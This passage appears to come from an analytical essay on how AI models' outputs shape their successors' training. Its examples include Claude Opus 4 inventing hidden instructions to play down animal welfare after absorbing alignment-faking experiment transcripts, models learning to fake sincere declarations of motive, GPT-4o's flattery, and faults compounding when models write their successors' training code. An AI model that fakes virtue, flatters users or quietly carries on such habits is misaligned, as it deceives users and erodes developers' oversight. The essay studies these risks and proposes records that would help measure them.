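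They answer that only statements that sound sincere have the effect, and that a model rewarded for hollow declarations of virtue would learn to fake it. That may be true, but testing it requires a measure of sincerity that does not depend on how the model turned out. With such a measure, a developer could train two copies from the same weights, removing sincere statements of motive from one copy's replies before scoring them and updating its weights, and then compare how well the copies behave in situations that were not in either's training.

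### Text and code passed to successors

A model's outputs can also affect the weights of a different model. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) describes an accidental case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken producer, and acted as if they had instructions to play down animal welfare. Both details came from a safety experiment that Anthropic had helped to publish. The new model's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment without the opening instructions that explained the fiction, and the model learned to invent the missing instructions. Anthropic does not state which models wrote the transcripts, though the experiment centred on Claude 3 Opus.

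Anthropic reports no comparison with a copy trained without the transcripts, but its explanation is convincing anyway. The invented company's name could hardly have reached the model except through text about the experiment. The errors were also most common when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or asked about animal welfare. A broad trait such as kindness can't be traced to its source in this way. Anthropic concluded from several small experiments that the transcripts were very unlikely to have changed the model's behaviour more generally.

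To repair this, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on prompts from the experiment, paired with replies based on how the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved. It chose Sonnet 3.7 because the transcripts had not influenced that model. The training removed most of the errors but not all. Anthropic also began adding identifying codes to transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from future training data.

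Models now also write much of the software that developers use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It covers the company's code in general, so it does not measure Claude's share of the software that trains new models.

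Code that a model writes can become part of the program that trains its successor, whereas a transcript is data on which that program computes an error. Much of this code may make little difference to the resulting model. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, for example, Claude speeds up a small training program that must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A change to the code that scores replies could matter far more, because it could alter the next model's character. People at Anthropic still choose the goals, but Anthropic warns that if models come to build their successors, today's rare faults could compound from one model to the next, though no one has observed this.

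Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies affected the weights of Claude Opus 4, which were never part of Claude Sonnet 3.7, so none of this is a whole acting on its own parts. The relation is closer to that of a teacher and a pupil, and even someone who rejects downward causation entirely can accept that it occurs.

The goblins could be a small case of what Campbell meant in his argument about termites, if the family of models is the whole and each model is a part. Rewarded replies from some models would then help to explain the weights of another. But each step from one model to the next is still an ordinary cause acting on something else.

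The distinction between the old model and the new one is less clear when a developer starts the new model from the old one's weights. The two are then earlier and later stages of one network, even if the company gives them different names. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5 began this way. If it did, the goblins in its training data belong to the same kind of loop as the flattering assistant's praise.

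### Records that would improve the evidence

Observation without controls can show that a trait rose after a change in training, and sometimes, as with Jones Foods, that particular text reached a particular model. It is poor at separating the effects of changes made together, which is the main difficulty with GPT-4o. Some of the missing comparisons may already exist, because OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them and built several versions of the April update. If it still has those models, it could run its newer flattery test on each and publish the scores. A version with every change except the thumbs signal would be especially useful.

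The most valuable record for studying the route through outputs would be a sample of replies from successive stages of training, with their scores from each reward signal. Outsiders could then check whether replies that stated a motive, or replies that gave praise, scored higher than others, and whether the difference appeared before or after such replies became common. Users' conversations are private, but developers could publish averages, or replies to prompts written for the purpose.

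Developers could also label the origin of training text, including which model wrote it, and disclose whether a new model starts from an older one's weights. The label matters because filtering out the word "goblin" might remove only the obvious examples of the habit. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model could pick up a trait from another model's text, even if the text never mentions the trait, when both models started from the same weights.

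Saved copies of the weights from repeated runs would cost more to keep and share, but they would show how much a model's character varies when only the random draws differ, and so whether luck could plausibly explain Claude 3 Opus's character. Enough copies might also include the two models that Woodward's test requires, which are equally flattering but have quite different weights.
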